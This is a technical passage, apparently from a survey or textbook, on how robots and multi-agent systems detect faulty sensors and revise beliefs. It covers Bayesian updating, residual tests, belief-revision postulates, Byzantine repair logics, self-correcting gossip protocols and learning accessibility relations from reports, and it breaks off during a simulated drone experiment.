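Robots 1 and 2 reported "occupied" and robot 3 reported "empty", and a limit of one fault implied that robot 3 was faulty. Now suppose that the only possible fault is a camera stuck at "occupied", as in the original shelf example. A robot with a faulty camera can no longer report "empty", so robot 3 is correct and the shelf is empty. The minimal conflict sets become {1} and {2}, and the only diagnosis is {1, 2}. The same three reports now lead to a different verdict on every robot. If the designer still allowed at most one fault, there would be no diagnosis, and the designer would have to conclude that one of these assumptions was wrong.

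A monitor's knowledge depends on the list of faults in the same way. What it knows is guaranteed to be true only if the model includes the actual world. The monitor with the camera and the scale "knows" that the camera is stuck when the scale registers no box, but only because the model includes no worlds with a broken scale. If the scale fails, the monitor raises a false alarm with complete certainty. Schiaparelli's designers had expected the lander to swing much less under its parachute than it did, so a monitor based on their model could have been wrong for the same reason.

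The methods also require a monitor that can be trusted to some extent. Bozzano and colleagues assume that their monitor never breaks down or misreads an observation. Schlögl and Schmid's procedure gives an agent true conclusions only if that agent is not itself faulty. Kaminka and Tambe's pilots have to know all the plans that could explain a teammate's behaviour. The teammate also has to act on its beliefs, which a Byzantine agent need not do.

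A longer list of possible faults makes a false verdict less likely but also leaves more possibilities open. If every kind of fault is possible, an agent cannot know that a teammate is faulty, whatever the teammate does. Designers can avoid part of this trade-off by detecting a fault separately from identifying it. To reject a negative altitude, a lander needs only the fact that it is above the ground during flight, and this check works even for faults that nobody has thought of. Identifying the faulty part usually requires a limit on the number of faults or a description of how each part can fail. An alarm is therefore often more reliable than the diagnosis that comes with it, so a robot that acts on the diagnosis should be able to reverse its decision.

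## Changing beliefs and trust after a fault is suspected

Suppose the robot at w4, whose camera is stuck at "occupied" in front of an empty shelf, hears from a second robot that the shelf is empty. If it is certain that its own reading is right, it must conclude that the second robot is mistaken, and ten more such reports would not change its mind. If it is not certain, it has no belief about the shelf in the sense of B, and may still be undecided after ten reports. A robot that uses the f+1 rule believes nothing until the number of reports reaches f+1, and is completely certain from then on. To weigh conflicting evidence, a robot needs finer distinctions, which it usually gets by giving each world a probability, or *degree of belief*.

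### The shelf example with probabilities

If occupied and empty shelves are equally likely, and the camera is stuck with probability 0.02 whatever is on the shelf, then out of 100 cases, 49 are at w1, 49 at w2, and one each at w3 and w4. Under Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies each world's weight by the probability of the new evidence in that world. The reading "occupied" is certain at w1, w3 and w4 and impossible at w2, so the weight of w2 becomes zero.

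A second robot, which is right 95 per cent of the time and whose errors are independent of the camera, now reports "empty". This report has probability 0.95 if the shelf is empty and 0.05 if it is occupied. Only the ratio of these probabilities matters, so the first robot can multiply the weight of w4 by 19 and leave the other weights unchanged. It does the same when a third robot, equally reliable and independent, also reports "empty".

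| | At first | Camera reads "occupied" | One robot reports "empty" | Two robots report "empty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of w1 (works, occupied) | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Weight of w2 (works, empty) | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of w3 (stuck, occupied) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of w4 (stuck, empty) | 1 | 1 | 19 | 361 |
| Odds of empty to occupied | 50:50 | 1:50 | 19:50 | 361:50 |
| Probability of empty | 50% | 2% | 28% | 88% |
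| Probability that the camera is stuck | 2% | 4% | 29% | 88% |

The probability that the camera is stuck rises from 2 to 88 per cent, although the robot never receives a report about the camera. The reading "occupied" alone doubles the probability, because a stuck camera always gives that reading and a working one gives it only half the time. After the reading, the only remaining world with an empty shelf is w4, where the camera is stuck, so any evidence that the shelf is empty is also evidence that the camera is stuck.

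This also changes how far the robot should trust its next reading. Suppose it moves on to another shelf, also equally likely to be occupied or empty, and the camera reads "occupied" again. If the chance of a stuck camera were still 2 per cent, the robot should be 98 per cent sure that the shelf is occupied. With an 88 per cent chance, it should be only 53 per cent sure, barely more than before the reading. A reading of "empty" would restore the robot's trust completely, since this camera cannot jam at "empty".

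Under the f+1 rule with f = 1, the two matching reports would have been enough to accept "empty". The calculation leaves a 12 per cent chance that the shelf is occupied and both robots are wrong. Whether 88 per cent is enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. If putting a box on an occupied shelf is ten times as bad as carrying it away from an empty one, the robot should put the box down only if the probability of "empty" is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. It should therefore wait for another report. A third independent "empty" would raise the probability to 99 per cent.

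A robot that assigned probability zero to a stuck camera at the start could never reach this conclusion, because the weight of w4 would stay at zero however many times the robot multiplied it by 19.

### Reports that are not independent

Multiplying by 19 twice is correct only if the two robots make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that the third robot repeats the second one's report 10 per cent of the time and otherwise looks for itself. It will then confirm a report of "empty" with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.955 if the shelf is empty, and with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145 if it is occupied. Its confirmation therefore multiplies the odds by 6.6 instead of 19.

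| How often the third robot repeats the second | Probability of empty after both reports |
|---|---|
| never | 88% |
| 10% of the time | 71% |
| half the time | 41% |
| always | 28% |

A small amount of copying greatly reduces how confident the robot should be, and a report that is always copied adds no information. Shared software or a shared cleaning accident can have the same effect even without copying. The robot would not notice the difference, because it receives the same two messages in every row of the table.

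### Testing a sensor against a prediction

A robot does not always need another robot to make it suspicious of a sensor. Many machines measure quantities that change gradually, such as distance, and run a program called an *estimator* that predicts each reading before it arrives. The best-known kind is the Kalman filter. The difference between the reading and the prediction is the *residual*, and a residual test checks whether it is too large to be ordinary noise. For a robot driving towards a wall, the test might go as follows:

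1. From its last estimate and its own movement, the robot predicts that the wall is 3.0 metres away. The standard deviation of this prediction is 0.3 metres.
2. The sensor's own noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. If the two errors are independent, the residual should have a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 metres.
3. A reading of 3.1 metres gives a residual of 0.1, or 0.2 standard deviations. A reading of 5.0 metres gives a residual of 2.0, or 4 standard deviations.
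4. The robot rejects readings more than 3 standard deviations from the prediction. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a working sensor gives such a reading about once in 370 times.

When the robot accepts a reading, it moves its estimate part of the way towards that reading, and the more uncertain the prediction was, the further it moves. Here it moves 0.3²/0.5², or 36 per cent, of the way. This adjustment can hide a slow drift in the sensor. Each reading is only slightly off, but the estimate moves towards it, so the next prediction is wrong in the same direction. The residuals stay small while the error grows. Engineers therefore often check the average of many residuals, which should be near zero for a working sensor.

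A large residual shows only that the reading and the prediction disagree, and the error may be in the prediction. If the robot's wheels slip, it may reject correct readings one after another. A stuck distance sensor passes the test while the robot stands still, just as a camera stuck at "occupied" appears to work when it faces full shelves.

### Noisy sensors in a logic of action

The estimator works with numbers, but a robot may also have to reason with statements such as "one of these two shelves is empty". *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, 1999) combines the two kinds of reasoning. The situation calculus is a logic for describing actions, in which a *situation* is a history of the actions so far and serves as a possible world.

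They describe each use of a position sensor as an action, sense-position(x, y), where x is the value on the display and y is the robot's true position. The robot observes only x, so it cannot distinguish sense-position(3.1, 3.0) from sense-position(3.1, 2.9). The reading is still informative because the action is possible only when x is within some distance c of y. After reading x, the robot knows that its position is between x − c and x + c. They treat movement similarly, assuming that the intended and actual distances differ by at most b. If the robot knows its position to within a, then after one move it knows its position only to within a + b.

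This definition of knowledge handles repeated readings poorly. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, a sensor accurate to within c = 2 gives many readings between 2.8 and 3.1. The robot knows only that the true value is between 1.1 and 4.8. A hundred more readings between 2.8 and 3.1 would not narrow this range, even though anyone seeing them would grow more confident that the value is close to 3.

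They therefore give every situation a weight. The robot's degree of belief in φ is the total weight of the situations where φ is true, divided by the total weight of all situations it considers possible. Each action also has a likelihood, which determines how the weights change when the robot acts or reads a sensor. The shelf weights of 49, 1 and 1 are a small example. Their version covers only discrete probabilities, and *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems* (2018) extends the approach to continuous noise.

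Setting a limit c on the sensor's error assumes that the sensor works. If a broken sensor with c = 2 reads 1 and then 6 while the robot stands still, the first reading puts the robot between −1 and 3 and the second puts it between 4 and 8, so no situation fits both. For the robot to handle such a fault, its designer has to include situations in which the sensor is broken and give them some weight.

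### Ranking worlds by plausibility

The probabilities may be hard to find if nobody knows how often this kind of camera jams. Simply deleting worlds can also fail. At w4 the robot takes only w1 seriously, so if a trusted technician announces that the shelf is empty, deleting w1 leaves it with no worlds, and it then believes every statement. The theory of *belief revision* avoids this by keeping less plausible worlds. The modeller ranks the worlds by plausibility, and the agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds that its evidence allows.

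For the shelf, we can give rank 0 to worlds with a working camera and rank 1 to worlds with a stuck one:

- After the reading "occupied", w1 is the only remaining world of rank 0. The robot believes that the shelf is occupied and that its camera works.
- If the technician then announces that the shelf is empty, only w4 remains. The robot believes that the shelf is empty and that its camera is stuck.
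- If the technician announces instead that the camera is stuck, w3 and w4 remain, with equal rank. The robot no longer has a belief about the shelf.

In the last case, the robot gives up "my sensor works" and every belief that depended on it, including "there is no room for my box" and "the stock record is out of date". The robot might instead stop assuming that its camera works without believing that the camera is stuck. It then takes w1, w3 and w4 all seriously, and again has no belief about the shelf.

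A robot can keep a belief after learning that one sensor has failed if another sensor supports it. Suppose the shelf also has a scale, which registers a box, and a world's rank is the number of broken devices in it. If the robot learns that its camera is stuck, the most plausible remaining world has a stuck camera, a working scale and an occupied shelf. The shelf can be empty only in worlds where the scale is broken too, and these have rank 2. The robot therefore still believes that the shelf is occupied, now because of the scale. If its beliefs had instead depended on the single assumption that both devices work, it could no longer have used either reading.

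The ranking also determines what a robot concludes from a series of tests. Friedman and Halpern use the diagnosis of electronic circuits as their example in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I* and *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*. An agent sets a circuit's input lines and observes its output lines. Its local state is the list of inputs and outputs so far, and the environment's state contains the *failure set* (the set of broken components) and the values on all the lines. Friedman and Halpern compare two ways of ranking failure sets. One ranks sets with fewer members above sets with more. The other ranks one set above another only if the second contains the first, so it does not compare {C} with {A, B}.

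A circuit has three inverters, which turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Component C receives the input and feeds both A and B, which each have their own output line. If everything works, both outputs equal the input. A broken component may give any output, and the set of broken components does not change during the tests.

| Input | Outputs | Believed failure sets, ranked by number | Believed failure sets, ranked by inclusion |
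|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | {C} | {C} or {A, B} |
| 0 | 0 and 1 | {A, B}, {A, C} or {B, C} | {A, B}, {A, C} or {B, C} |

After the test with input 1, an agent that ranks diagnoses by the number of faults believes that only C is broken. In the test with input 0, A and B give different outputs. Both are inverters fed from the same line, so at least one of them must be broken. The agent has to replace {C} with pairs of faulty inverters, including {A, B}, which it had rejected. An agent that ranks diagnoses by inclusion never rejected {A, B}. It keeps that pair and replaces {C} with {A, C} and {B, C}.

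Counting faults gives a definite answer sooner, but it makes sense only if the components are about equally likely to fail. If C fails one time in a million, and A and B each fail independently one time in a hundred, then {A, B} is a hundred times as probable as {C}. Ranking by inclusion is safer when the designer does not know these rates.

Sink (2026), in *Simplicial Semantics for Belief Revision*, objects that such rankings tend to be arbitrary and proposes deriving them from the agents. A world is a combination of the agents' perspectives, and two worlds are nearer if they share more perspectives. When an announcement shows that an agent's belief is false, the agent moves to a nearby world where the announcement is true. The modeller doesn't have to invent a ranking, but nearness then depends on which agents are in the model. Ten robots with the same camera would count as ten perspectives,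 which is the same mistake as treating copied reports as independent.

### Revising the beliefs of a whole team

Logicians judge methods of revision by *postulates*, conditions that a reasonable method should meet. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard list for one agent in 1985. One of their postulates, *success*, requires the agent to believe the new information. Another, *vacuity*, requires the agent to keep all its old beliefs, and draw every conclusion from them, if the new information does not contradict them. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added postulates for repeated revision in 1997.

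With several agents, one agent's change of mind may affect what the others believe about it. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, adapted both lists to this case. A single Kripke model represents all the agents' beliefs, and a revision makes one agent, a, believe some fact φ about the world. Most of their postulates compare only the agents' beliefs about the world, not their beliefs about one another. They also added a postulate that a's revision must not make another agent's beliefs contradictory. They tested three methods:

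| Method | What happens when a learns φ | Postulates for a single revision | Postulates for repeated revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-meet | a drops the worlds where φ is false; if none would remain, all the agents first lose all their beliefs | all | three of five |
| Event-based | a drops the worlds where φ is false; if none would remain, a changes each world so that φ is true | all | some only under extra conditions |
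| Simplified event-based | a always changes each world so that φ is true | all, according to their theorem | all, according to their theorem |

Under full-meet revision, a brief sensor misreading can make robots lose unrelated beliefs. Suppose a robot believes that the shelf is empty and the charger is free. A false reading of "occupied" contradicts the first belief, so every robot loses all its beliefs, and this one now believes only that the shelf is occupied. When a later reading corrects the mistake, the robot believes again that the shelf is empty, but it does not regain its belief about the charger, and its teammates do not regain their beliefs. This violates a postulate for repeated revision, which requires that if new information contradicts what the agent has just learned, the result should be the same as if the agent had learned only the new information.

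A small example conflicts with the theorem about the simplified method, which otherwise looks like the best of the three. Suppose a robot believes that a lamp over the shelf is on exactly when the shelf is occupied, and has no other belief about either. Its possible worlds are "occupied, lamp on" and "empty, lamp off". It then learns that the shelf is occupied. Vacuity requires it to conclude that the lamp is on, since the news contradicts nothing it believed. The simplified method instead turns "empty, lamp off" into "occupied, lamp off", so the robot does not conclude that the lamp is on. In their closing discussion, Thielscher and Son make a weaker claim than the theorem, that their operators satisfy most of the postulates but not all.

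Changing each world in this way makes sense if somebody has just put a box on the shelf, because the lamp may not have reacted yet. It is wrong if the box was there all along and the robot has only now found out. When its reading changes, the robot therefore has to decide whether the shelf has changed or its earlier belief was mistaken, and the postulates do not specify how to decide.

Both event-based methods make the revision private. If a robot learns that its camera is stuck, its teammates still believe that it trusts the camera, and they may keep expecting it to act on the camera's readings until it tells them about the fault.

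### Repairing an agent and its memory

So far the faulty device has stayed faulty, and the others have worked around it. That approach fails once more than f agents are faulty, so critical systems also detect faulty components, isolate them, repair them and bring them back into service. The framework of Kuznets and colleagues cannot describe such a recovery, because one fault makes an agent faulty for the rest of the run. *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and colleagues, 2024) presents a logic in which a faulty agent can become correct again.

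A repair is an update of the model. The designer writes a formula for each agent, and after the update the agent is correct at exactly those worlds where its formula was true before. To repair agent a under some condition φ, the formula is "a is correct, or φ". The first half ensures that a correct agent stays correct. The choice of φ describes the repair policy:

| Condition for repairing a | Difficulty |
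|---|---|
| b knows that a is faulty | no agent can know this about another if faults are Byzantine |
| b believes that a is faulty | b may be faulty itself |
| f+1 agents believe that a is faulty | none, if at most f agents are faulty |
| a knows that it is faulty | a may never find out |

If f+1 agents believe that agent a is faulty, then a is faulty by the f+1 rule. Repairing a leaves at most f − 1 faulty agents, which restores some of the team's margin for error.

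A cautious designer could drop the first half of the formula and keep only "a knows that it is faulty". An agent that knows it is faulty then becomes correct, and every other agent deliberately fails. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues intend this for dangerous situations, where an agent that might be faulty should stop until someone can repair it.

Repairing an agent does not correct its memory. Suppose a technician replaces the stuck camera at w4. The next reading will be accurate, but the robot's log still contains "occupied" for this shelf. Before the repair, a robot that assumed it was correct could rely on its records, because a correct robot's records were true. After the repair, the robot is correct but still has a false record. The same problem arises with actions. After a repair, a robot that falsely remembers putting down its box may follow its protocol perfectly and go to fetch another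 box with the first one still in its gripper.

The logic therefore includes a second kind of change, *state recovery*, which replaces selected entries in an agent's local state. In practice, a system may do this by regularly overwriting each agent's state with a version that the majority agrees on, returning to a saved checkpoint, or replaying logged messages.

The main example is a protocol for sending data packets over an unreliable line. Each message carries one extra bit, which alternates between 0 and 1 so that the receiver can tell a new packet from a repeated one. The receiver stores the bit it expects next, q, and a backup, p, which is always the opposite of q while everything works. If a fault flips q, the protocol can get stuck, with each side waiting for the other. The repair takes three steps:

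1. The receiver compares p and q. If they are equal, it knows that it is faulty.
2. An update makes it correct.
3. The receiver sets q to the opposite of p.

Afterwards, the receiver knows the right value of q and knows that it is itself correct. It can know this because its only possible fault is a flipped q, whereas a Byzantine agent could never know that it is correct. The sender does not know whether the repair has taken place, and still considers it possible that the receiver is faulty. The example assumes that the backup is reliable. If p could flip too, equal bits would mean only that one of them was wrong, and step 3 might replace a correct q with a false one.

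The logic describes the moment when a repair succeeds, not how to carry out the repair. It is meant for checking a designer's specification. Even a correctly programmed repair procedure will fail if the specification leads it to repair the wrong agents, or if a repaired agent cannot get the information it needs to recover its state.

### Correcting errors without a coordinator

If the fault is in a message rather than an agent, the agents may be able to correct the resulting false beliefs themselves. In *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols*, Cignarale, van Ditmarsch and colleagues (2026) study agents that each start with one secret bit and call each other in pairs. In every call, the two agents exchange all the bits they hold. At most one bit in the whole process arrives with the wrong value, and all the agents know this.

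Suppose Ann calls Bob to learn his bit, which is 1:

| Values that Ann has received | Ann's state |
|---|---|
| 1 | correct belief, but not knowledge, because this call may have contained the error |
| 1, 1 | knowledge, because two errors are impossible |
| 1, 0 | conflict, so she keeps both values |
| 1, 0, 1 | knowledge that the bit is 1, so she deletes the 0 |

In the last row, Ann also learns that every other bit she holds is right, since the one possible error has already happened.

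The agents may all agree on a false value before they reach the true one. In one example with four agents, Ann receives Bob's bit wrongly and passes the wrong value to the other two before she corrects her own copy in further calls with Bob. Each agent now holds one value for every bit and sees no conflict, but two of them are wrong about Bob's bit. So the agents can't safely stop calling just because they seem to agree. If every pair keeps calling, all the agents eventually know all the bits, and Cignarale and colleagues prove that no later error can undo this.

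The extra certainty requires extra calls. Without errors, four agents need eight calls before everyone knows that everyone has all the bits. When one error is possible, a simple schedule in which every pair calls twice takes twelve calls, even if no error happens.

The result also depends on what the agents remember. Cignarale and colleagues consider agents that store only their latest call with each other agent. Such an agent may hear the value 1 from Bob a thousand times and still be in doubt after a single 0, because it compares the 0 with only one earlier value. It may also hear a false value from all three teammates when two of them are only repeating what it told them. An agent that remembers its earlier calls can discount these repetitions.

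### Revising the assumptions behind the evidence

Every correction method here depends on assumptions the designer made before any evidence arrived, such as the probability of 0.02, the ranking of worlds or the limit of one error. Cignarale (2025), in *On A priori Belief Updates in the Epistemic Analysis of Distributed Systems*, calls them *a priori beliefs* and avoids calling them knowledge because they can be false. They determine which runs the model contains, and an agent can use what it learns while the system is running only to choose among these runs.

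If the agent's experience fits none of the runs, at least one of the assumptions is wrong. For example, a robot that assumes f = 1 may receive two reports of "occupied" and two of "empty" for the same shelf at the same time. Cignarale points out that an agent in a conventional system can usually respond to such a mismatch only by considering itself faulty, although the designer may have made the mistake.

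The thesis describes two ways to change the assumptions. In a *global* update, the designer works out a new model and restarts the whole system with it. In a *local* update, an agent discovers the mismatch and changes its own model while the system is running. Local updates would suit systems that have to adapt without human help. The methods are meant to preserve as much of the old model as possible, so that correcting one assumption does not disturb unrelated beliefs.

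These tools carry out a revision, but finding the right new assumption is harder. Cignarale compares solving that problem in general to discovering how Einstein arrived at relativity. The robot with f = 1 might raise its limit to 2, or suspect that the shelf's label was ambiguous and the pairs had looked at different shelves. If it raises the limit, it will need three matching reports instead of two. Its teammates will still accept two, because local updates in the thesis are private.

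## Learning from reports which agents know and which only believe

Most of the logical methods so far start from a model in which a designer has already drawn the arrows. Real systems rarely come with these arrows. A robot's software contains no list of the worlds the robot cannot tell apart, and its builders may not know what has gone wrong since they last tested it. They are more likely to have a record of what the robot reported and what was actually on the shelves at the time. Sulc and Naddour (2026), in *Modal Logic Neural Networks*, describe how to infer an accessibility relation from such data. One can then check whether the relation satisfies axiom T, and so whether the robot's "I know" expresses knowledge or only belief.

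### Arrows with adjustable strength

Sulc and Naddour replace the set of arrows with a matrix A. Its entry A[w, w′] is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the agent at w leaves w′ open. Truth values also run from 0 to 1, and V[w, φ] is the truth value of φ at w. "In all accessible worlds" (□) and "in some accessible world" (◇) then become:

- □φ at w = the minimum, over all w′, of (1 − A[w, w′]) + V[w′, φ]
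- ◇φ at w = the maximum, over all w′, of A[w, w′] + V[w′, φ] − 1

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. If every entry is 0 or 1, these formulas agree with the usual truth conditions, because a world with entry 0 contributes at least 1 to the minimum and so doesn't affect the result, while a world with entry 1 contributes the truth value of φ there.

Suppose the robot from the shelf example is at w1, and the row of the matrix for w1 has the entries below.

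| World | Entry A | "Occupied" | (1 − A) + V for "occupied" | A + V − 1 for "empty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| w2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| w3 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| w4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The smallest number in the fourth column is 0.4, so "the robot knows that the shelf is occupied" is true to degree 0.4. The largest number in the last column is 0.6, so "for all the robot knows, the shelf is empty" is true to degree 0.6.

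Each report is a formula that should be true at the world where the robot made it, and its loss is 1 minus its truth value. If the robot reports at w1 that it knows the shelf is occupied, the loss is 0.6, and only lowering the entry for w4 can reduce it. If the robot reports that it does not know whether the shelf is occupied, then "possibly occupied" and "possibly empty" should both be true. "Possibly occupied" is already true, but "possibly empty" has a loss of 0.4, which can be reduced by raising the entry for w4.

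A computer finds the matrix by gradient descent. It works out how a small change in each entry would affect the total cost, adjusts all the entries slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. An ordinary minimum depends on only one world at a time, so Sulc and Naddour use a smooth version:

smin(x) = −τ log Σ exp(−x_i / τ)

The number τ, called the temperature, controls the smoothing. With τ = 0.1, the fourth column gives 0.399 instead of 0.4, and about 99 per cent of the adjustment goes to the entry for w4.

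In the full method, each truth value is an interval with a lower bound L and an upper bound U. If the evidence for a formula and the evidence against it are both strong, L can exceed U, and no truth value satisfies both bounds. The loss then includes the gap, max(0, L − U). This term measures contradiction within the evidence, while the other term measures contradiction between a report and the matrix.

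### Eight shelves and four boxes

*Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) tests the method on a simulated warehouse with eight shelves and four boxes. Each world is one choice of which four shelves hold boxes, so there are 70 worlds. Robot 1's camera covers shelves 1 to 4, robot 2's covers 3 to 5, robot 3's covers 5 to 8, and robot 4's covers only 2 and 7.

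Every robot knows that there are four boxes, so it can know more than it sees. If robot 2 sees three empty shelves, the boxes must be on four of the other five. For any two of those five, the robot knows that at least one is occupied, without knowing which.

For each shelf, each robot reports "I know it is occupied", "I know it is empty" or "I do not know". The learning program received 28 of the 70 placements, along with the robots' reports for each. It did not receive the list of shelves each camera covers or any information about which placements a robot can tell apart.

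The program needs both "I know" and "I do not know" reports. "I know" is a □ formula. If every entry in the matrix is 0, no world is accessible to the robot, so all its □ formulas are true because there is no accessible world where they could be false. "I do not know" combines two ◇ formulas, that the shelf may be occupied and that it may be empty. If every entry is 1, both are always true, because some placements have a box on that shelf and others do not. The matrix became all 0s when Sulc trained only on "I know" reports, and all 1s when the training used only "I do not know" reports.

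Sulc compared two ways of storing the matrix. The *dense* form has a separate entry for each of the 4,900 pairs of placements, and every entry starts at 0.02. The *metric* form has nine numbers per robot: a weight for each shelf and one overall offset. If two placements differ on a shelf with a large weight, the entry for that pair is small. A large weight therefore means the robot sees the shelf.

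In all five runs, the metric form found exactly which shelves each camera covers and reproduced every report for the 42 placements that Sulc had held back. The dense form failed on those placements. No report had tested their rows, so the entries stayed at 0.02 and the robots appeared to know everything. A low entry can therefore mean either that the evidence rules out a world or that there is no evidence about it.

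The metric form did well because its structure matches how the simulator produced the reports. But when Sulc started the weights too low, 20 to 30 per cent of the runs settled on a wrong set of shelves. The loss in those runs was two to five times higher, so a user could recognise them without knowing the answer.

Simpler methods predict the reports about as well. Logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, reproduced 99 per cent of the held-back reports. A Kripke model that Sulc built by hand reproduced all of them, assuming that a robot sees the shelves it always claims to know about.

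The learned relation outperforms the classifier on questions that never occurred in training, such as whether robot 1 knows that robot 2 knows that shelf 3 is occupied. The metric form answered all four kinds of new question without error. The classifier, which has to build its answers from single-shelf reports, scored 0.03 to 0.05 lower. For example, it counts "shelf 1 or shelf 2 is occupied" as known only if one part is known, which is wrong when robot 2 sees three empty shelves.

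### A camera stuck on one shelf

Sulc then made robot 3's camera stick at "occupied" on shelf 7. That shelf is empty in 35 of the 70 placements, and in each of these robot 3 still reports "I know that shelf 7 is occupied". In four of the 35, shelves 5, 6 and 8 hold boxes. The robot then counts four boxes on its own shelves and concludes that shelves 1 to 4 are all empty, although the fourth box is on one of them. This adds four false reports, for a total of 39.

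Sulc trained the dense form on all 70 placements without imposing any axiom, then scored each robot's matrix on the axioms. Axiom T requires every world to have an arrow to itself, so its score is the average of the diagonal entries A[w, w]. The robots with working cameras scored 0.96 to 0.98, while Robot 3 scored 0.48.

This result follows from the formula for □. Let s be a placement where shelf 7 is empty. For the statement "shelf 7 is occupied", s contributes (1 − A[s, s]) + 0 to the minimum. The report "I know that shelf 7 is occupied" can be fully true at s only if this sum is 1, so A[s, s] must be 0. In the 35 placements where shelf 7 is occupied, the camera is right and the diagonal entry can be 1. The average diagonal entry for a perfectly learned relation is therefore 35/70, or 0.50.

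The learned score is slightly lower, at least partly because of the placement with boxes on shelves 5 to 8. In that placement, robot 3 reports that it knows about all eight shelves, so no "I do not know" report raises the diagonal entry above its starting value of 0.02.

Robot 3 scored well on the other axioms, so by this test it fails only T. T distinguishes S5 from KD45, so robot 3's "I know" expresses belief. In the original shelf model, K satisfied S5 even for a robot with a stuck camera, because the worlds also described the state of the camera. Sulc's worlds describe only the boxes, so the fault appears as a missing arrow from the real placement to itself, and the matrix the program learns for robot 3 corresponds to R_B, not R_K.

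Averaging the scores hides a second failure. Sulc also scores symmetry, the condition that every arrow has a matching arrow back. Symmetry must fail if T fails while D and 4 hold. D gives every x an arrow to some y, symmetry would give an arrow back, and 4 would then give an arrow from x to itself, as T requires. When shelf 7 is empty, robot 3's arrows lead to placements where it is occupied, and none lead back. There are only 152 of these one-way arrows, each affecting two of the 4,900 ordered pairs, so even robot 3's true relation would score about 0.94 for symmetry.

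Averages are even less informative for axioms 4 and 5. A triple of worlds x, y and z tests transitivity only if the entries from x to y and from y to z add up to more than 1. Otherwise, the formula counts the axiom as satisfied, whatever the entry from x to z. One relation that Sulc and Naddour learned from aircraft engine data scored a perfect 1.00 for transitivity although no triple tested it. They therefore also measure how many triples test the axiom, and compare the score with those of randomly shuffled copies of the matrix.

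The T score does not have this problem, but it depends on how often the camera is right. With seven boxes on the eight shelves, shelf 7 would be empty in only one of eight placements, and a perfectly learned relation for robot 3 would score 0.88. If the reports came only from placements where shelf 7 is occupied, robot 3 would pass the test, because its beliefs about that shelf would all be true by luck. An engineer should also look at the diagonal entries, since an entry near 0 marks a placement where the robot was wrong.

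### Imposing axiom T or checking it

A designer who expects the robots to have knowledge might build T into the training. Sulc tried this in two ways, with opposite results.

One way is to fix every diagonal entry at 1. When shelf 7 is empty, the real placement then contributes 0 to the minimum for "shelf 7 is occupied", and no change elsewhere in the matrix can make robot 3's report true. After training, 39 reports were still violated. All came from robot 3 and 35 were about shelf 7, so the fault was easy to locate.

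The other way is to add a penalty to the loss whenever the matrix departs from S5. The program can then violate some reports to reduce the penalty. Robot 3's camera is faulty, but only 7 per cent of its 560 reports, eight for each placement, are false. Under the penalties its T score rose to 0.98, as if the camera worked.

| Training | Robot 3's score for T | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| no axiom imposed | 0.48 | low diagonal entries |
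| T fixed exactly | 1 | 39 violated reports |
| penalties for departing from S5 | 0.98 | a slightly worse fit to its reports (0.91 instead of 0.96) |
| penalties for axioms 4 and 5 only | 0.49 | low diagonal entries |

Soft penalties are useful when reports are scarce. When the program had reports for only 10 per cent of the placements, S5 penalties raised the dense form's accuracy on the rest from 0.21 to 0.91. They do this by copying what the program has learned about one placement to others that the robot cannot tell apart from it. S5 penalties therefore make the best use of a few reports, but they also hide a broken camera. Sulc recommends imposing only axioms known to hold, and leaving out T wherever an agent might have false beliefs.

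The program has the true placement for every report, so it could also find the 39 false reports by comparing the two, without any logic. In Sulc's own counts, the violated reports and the false reports match for every robot and shelf. The axiom scores would be more useful if nobody knew the true placements, but then the warehouse program could not have learned the matrix in the same way. Sulc and Naddour's method can also learn the truth values, but the warehouse experiment does not test whether it could find a stuck camera while doing so.

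### Finding an inconsistent person in a story

An agent can also have a false belief because it missed an event. In one of Sulc's examples, Anne and Bob are in a kitchen with a ball in a box. Bob leaves, and Anne moves the ball to a basket. Here a world is a set of events that may have happened. In the actual world, someone put the ball in the box and Anne then moved it. Bob saw only the first event, so his one arrow leads to a world where the ball is still in the box. His relation fails T at the actual world, as robot 3's does when shelf 7 is empty.

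In this experiment, a small neural network estimates from the text who saw which event, and these estimates determine the matrix. Sulc trained the network only on answers to simple questions, such as where Bob thinks the ball is. To answer "where does Anne think Bob thinks the ball is?", the program applies □ twice. The program answered 95 per cent of the simple questions correctly and 79 per cent of the questions with four levels of nesting. When Sulc trained the same network to answer directly, without □, the figures were 68 and 38 per cent.

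To test whether the program could find a faulty source, Sulc changed one person's report in each of 200 stories to name a wrong container. The program calculated how much each person's reports contradicted what that person should believe. The person with the largest contradiction was the one whose report had been changed in 97% of the stories, compared with 20% by chance.

The task was fairly easy, because Sulc planted one error in each story and used no stories in which people lie. All the stories also followed fixed templates. A simple rule could work out the answers from a list of who was in the room for each event, so the network's contribution was to extract this information from the text.

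### Drones that check one another

In Sulc's drone experiment, also a simulation, five drones map unfamiliar terrain with three obstacles and then carry a baton across it in a three-leg relay. Three drones are healthy. One is honest but inaccurate, with errors of about 0.7 units in an area 10 units wide. The fifth, an attacker, broadcasts a false position beside an obstacle and reports that the area is clear.

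On calibration flights, the drones report which of the others they can see, and the program learns how far each one sees. During the mission, Sulc treats what a drone sees as knowledge and what other drones tell it as belief. A check fails when the two conflict:

- Drone b says it is at a place where drone a would see it, but a sees nothing there.
- Drone b says it sees a drone at a place where a can see that there is none.
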